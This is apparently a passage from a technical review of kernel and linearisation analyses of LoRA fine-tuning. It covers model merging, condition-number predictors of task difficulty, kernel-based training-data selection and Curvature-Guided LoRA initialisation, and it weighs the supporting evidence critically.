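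Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, provide indirect evidence against linearity. They fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a series of tasks and merge the resulting weights. In a linearised model, the effects of two weight changes on the output add up, which should reduce interference between tasks. They therefore train the linearised model itself, and find that the merged models do better than after normal fine-tuning. They also cite work reporting that fine-tuning already stays largely linear, but if it were linear enough for merging, replacing the network with its linearised model would make little difference.

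The kernel is most likely to change when fine-tuning has to move the weights far. A task unlike the pre-training data requires a large Δ, and the LoRA calculation then gives substantial kernel growth. Training also departs from the linearised path when it runs for a long time with hard labels or when the learning rate is above the stability threshold, as in random networks. In these cases, high cosine similarity on one task is weak evidence that training is linearised.

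### Using the kernel to compare tasks and layers

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also asked whether the kernel before fine-tuning predicts the result. They computed it on 32 random training examples and used the regularised condition number

(λ_max + 0.0001) / (λ_min + 0.0001),

where λ_max and λ_min are the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The smallest was nearly always close to zero, so the condition number mostly measures the largest one. Its calculation took between 33 and 245 seconds. Fine-tuning took between 3 minutes and almost 13 hours.

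When the same matrices were adapted in every task, a higher condition number generally went with worse results. For the key matrices (one of the three kinds of matrix in an attention layer) of three layers, the condition number was 2,320 on CoLA, 451 on SST-2, 39 on Yelp reviews and 9.6 on IMDb reviews. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 73 to 89 percent. This pattern was less reliable in OPT-125M, another small language model, where IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310) but its accuracy was 12 points lower.

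The choice of layers is a harder test, because the task stays the same. Four choices of layers and matrices gave these ranges:

| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.15% to 73.44% |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.68% to 83.60% |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20% to 88.24% |
| IMDb | 9.6 to 5,899 | 89.49% to 89.56% |

On Yelp, the condition number varied by a factor of 100 and accuracy by only 0.04 points. According to the paper, values for different kinds or numbers of parameters aren't directly comparable, because the constant 0.0001 should change with them. In a separate comparison based on the largest eigenvalue, the kernel did identify the layers with the lowest training loss on CoLA and SST-2. The evidence is stronger for using the kernel to tell hard tasks from easy ones than for using it to choose layers.

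Their theory doesn't explain the correlation either. It gives an upper bound on the training loss that depends on λ_min and a lower bound that depends on λ_max. When λ_min is close to zero, the upper bound is no better than the loss from predicting zero for every example. A larger λ_max only reduces the lower bound, so a high condition number does not necessarily mean a high loss.

### Choosing training data and starting points

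Wang and colleagues used the kernel to choose training data. They had 1,000 examples from a specialised field, such as medicine or law, and wanted to add 9,000 from a general collection of 1.8 million. They first narrowed the collection by similarity of the model's internal representations, then scored each remaining candidate by its average kernel value with the specialised examples. A high score means that a gradient step on the candidate strongly changes the model's outputs on the specialised examples.

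To reduce the computation, they replaced the kernel over all outputs with the inner product of the gradients of the summed outputs, restricted the gradients to the LoRA parameters and compressed them with a random projection. Summing the outputs adds a cross term for every pair of different outputs. Each cross term was small in their measurements, but a language model has so many outputs that the terms must also largely cancel for their sum to be small.

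Fine-tuning on the selected data improved Llama3-8B-Instruct by 8.7 points and Qwen3-8B by 5.1, averaged over four fields. Fine-tuning on the specialised examples alone improved them by 0.8 and 0.9 points. Some of the difference comes from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped. But kernel selection did better than both random selection and LESS, an existing selection method, which is good evidence that the scores contain useful information.

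*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) uses the linearised model to choose LoRA's starting matrices, A and B. With squared loss, the linearised model gives explicit formulas for the outputs after full fine-tuning and after LoRA, and A and B are chosen to make the two agree as closely as possible on the training data. The solution rescales the gradient of the loss with respect to W by an approximate curvature matrix, which reduces the weight of directions that barely affect the outputs. The leading singular directions of the rescaled gradient then determine A and B. In theory, adapters of rank r can match 2r of these directions, but the practical algorithm uses the same r directions for both matrices so that the first training step also resembles full fine-tuning.

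On LLaMA 2-7B, the method scored 56.1 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 50.6 percent for a standard variant of LoRA and 52.2 percent for the best competing choice of starting matrices. With RoBERTa-base on CoLA, it scored 80.8 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for full fine-tuning. Computing the starting matrices for LLaMA took 20 seconds.

Zheng and Proutiere assume the linearised regime and cite earlier work in support, so their accuracy figures do not test it. They also give another explanation for part of the gain on RoBERTa. The new output layer starts with random weights, which makes the first gradients noisy, and the rescaling reduces that noise. This benefit would remain even if fine-tuning later moved far from the linearised path.
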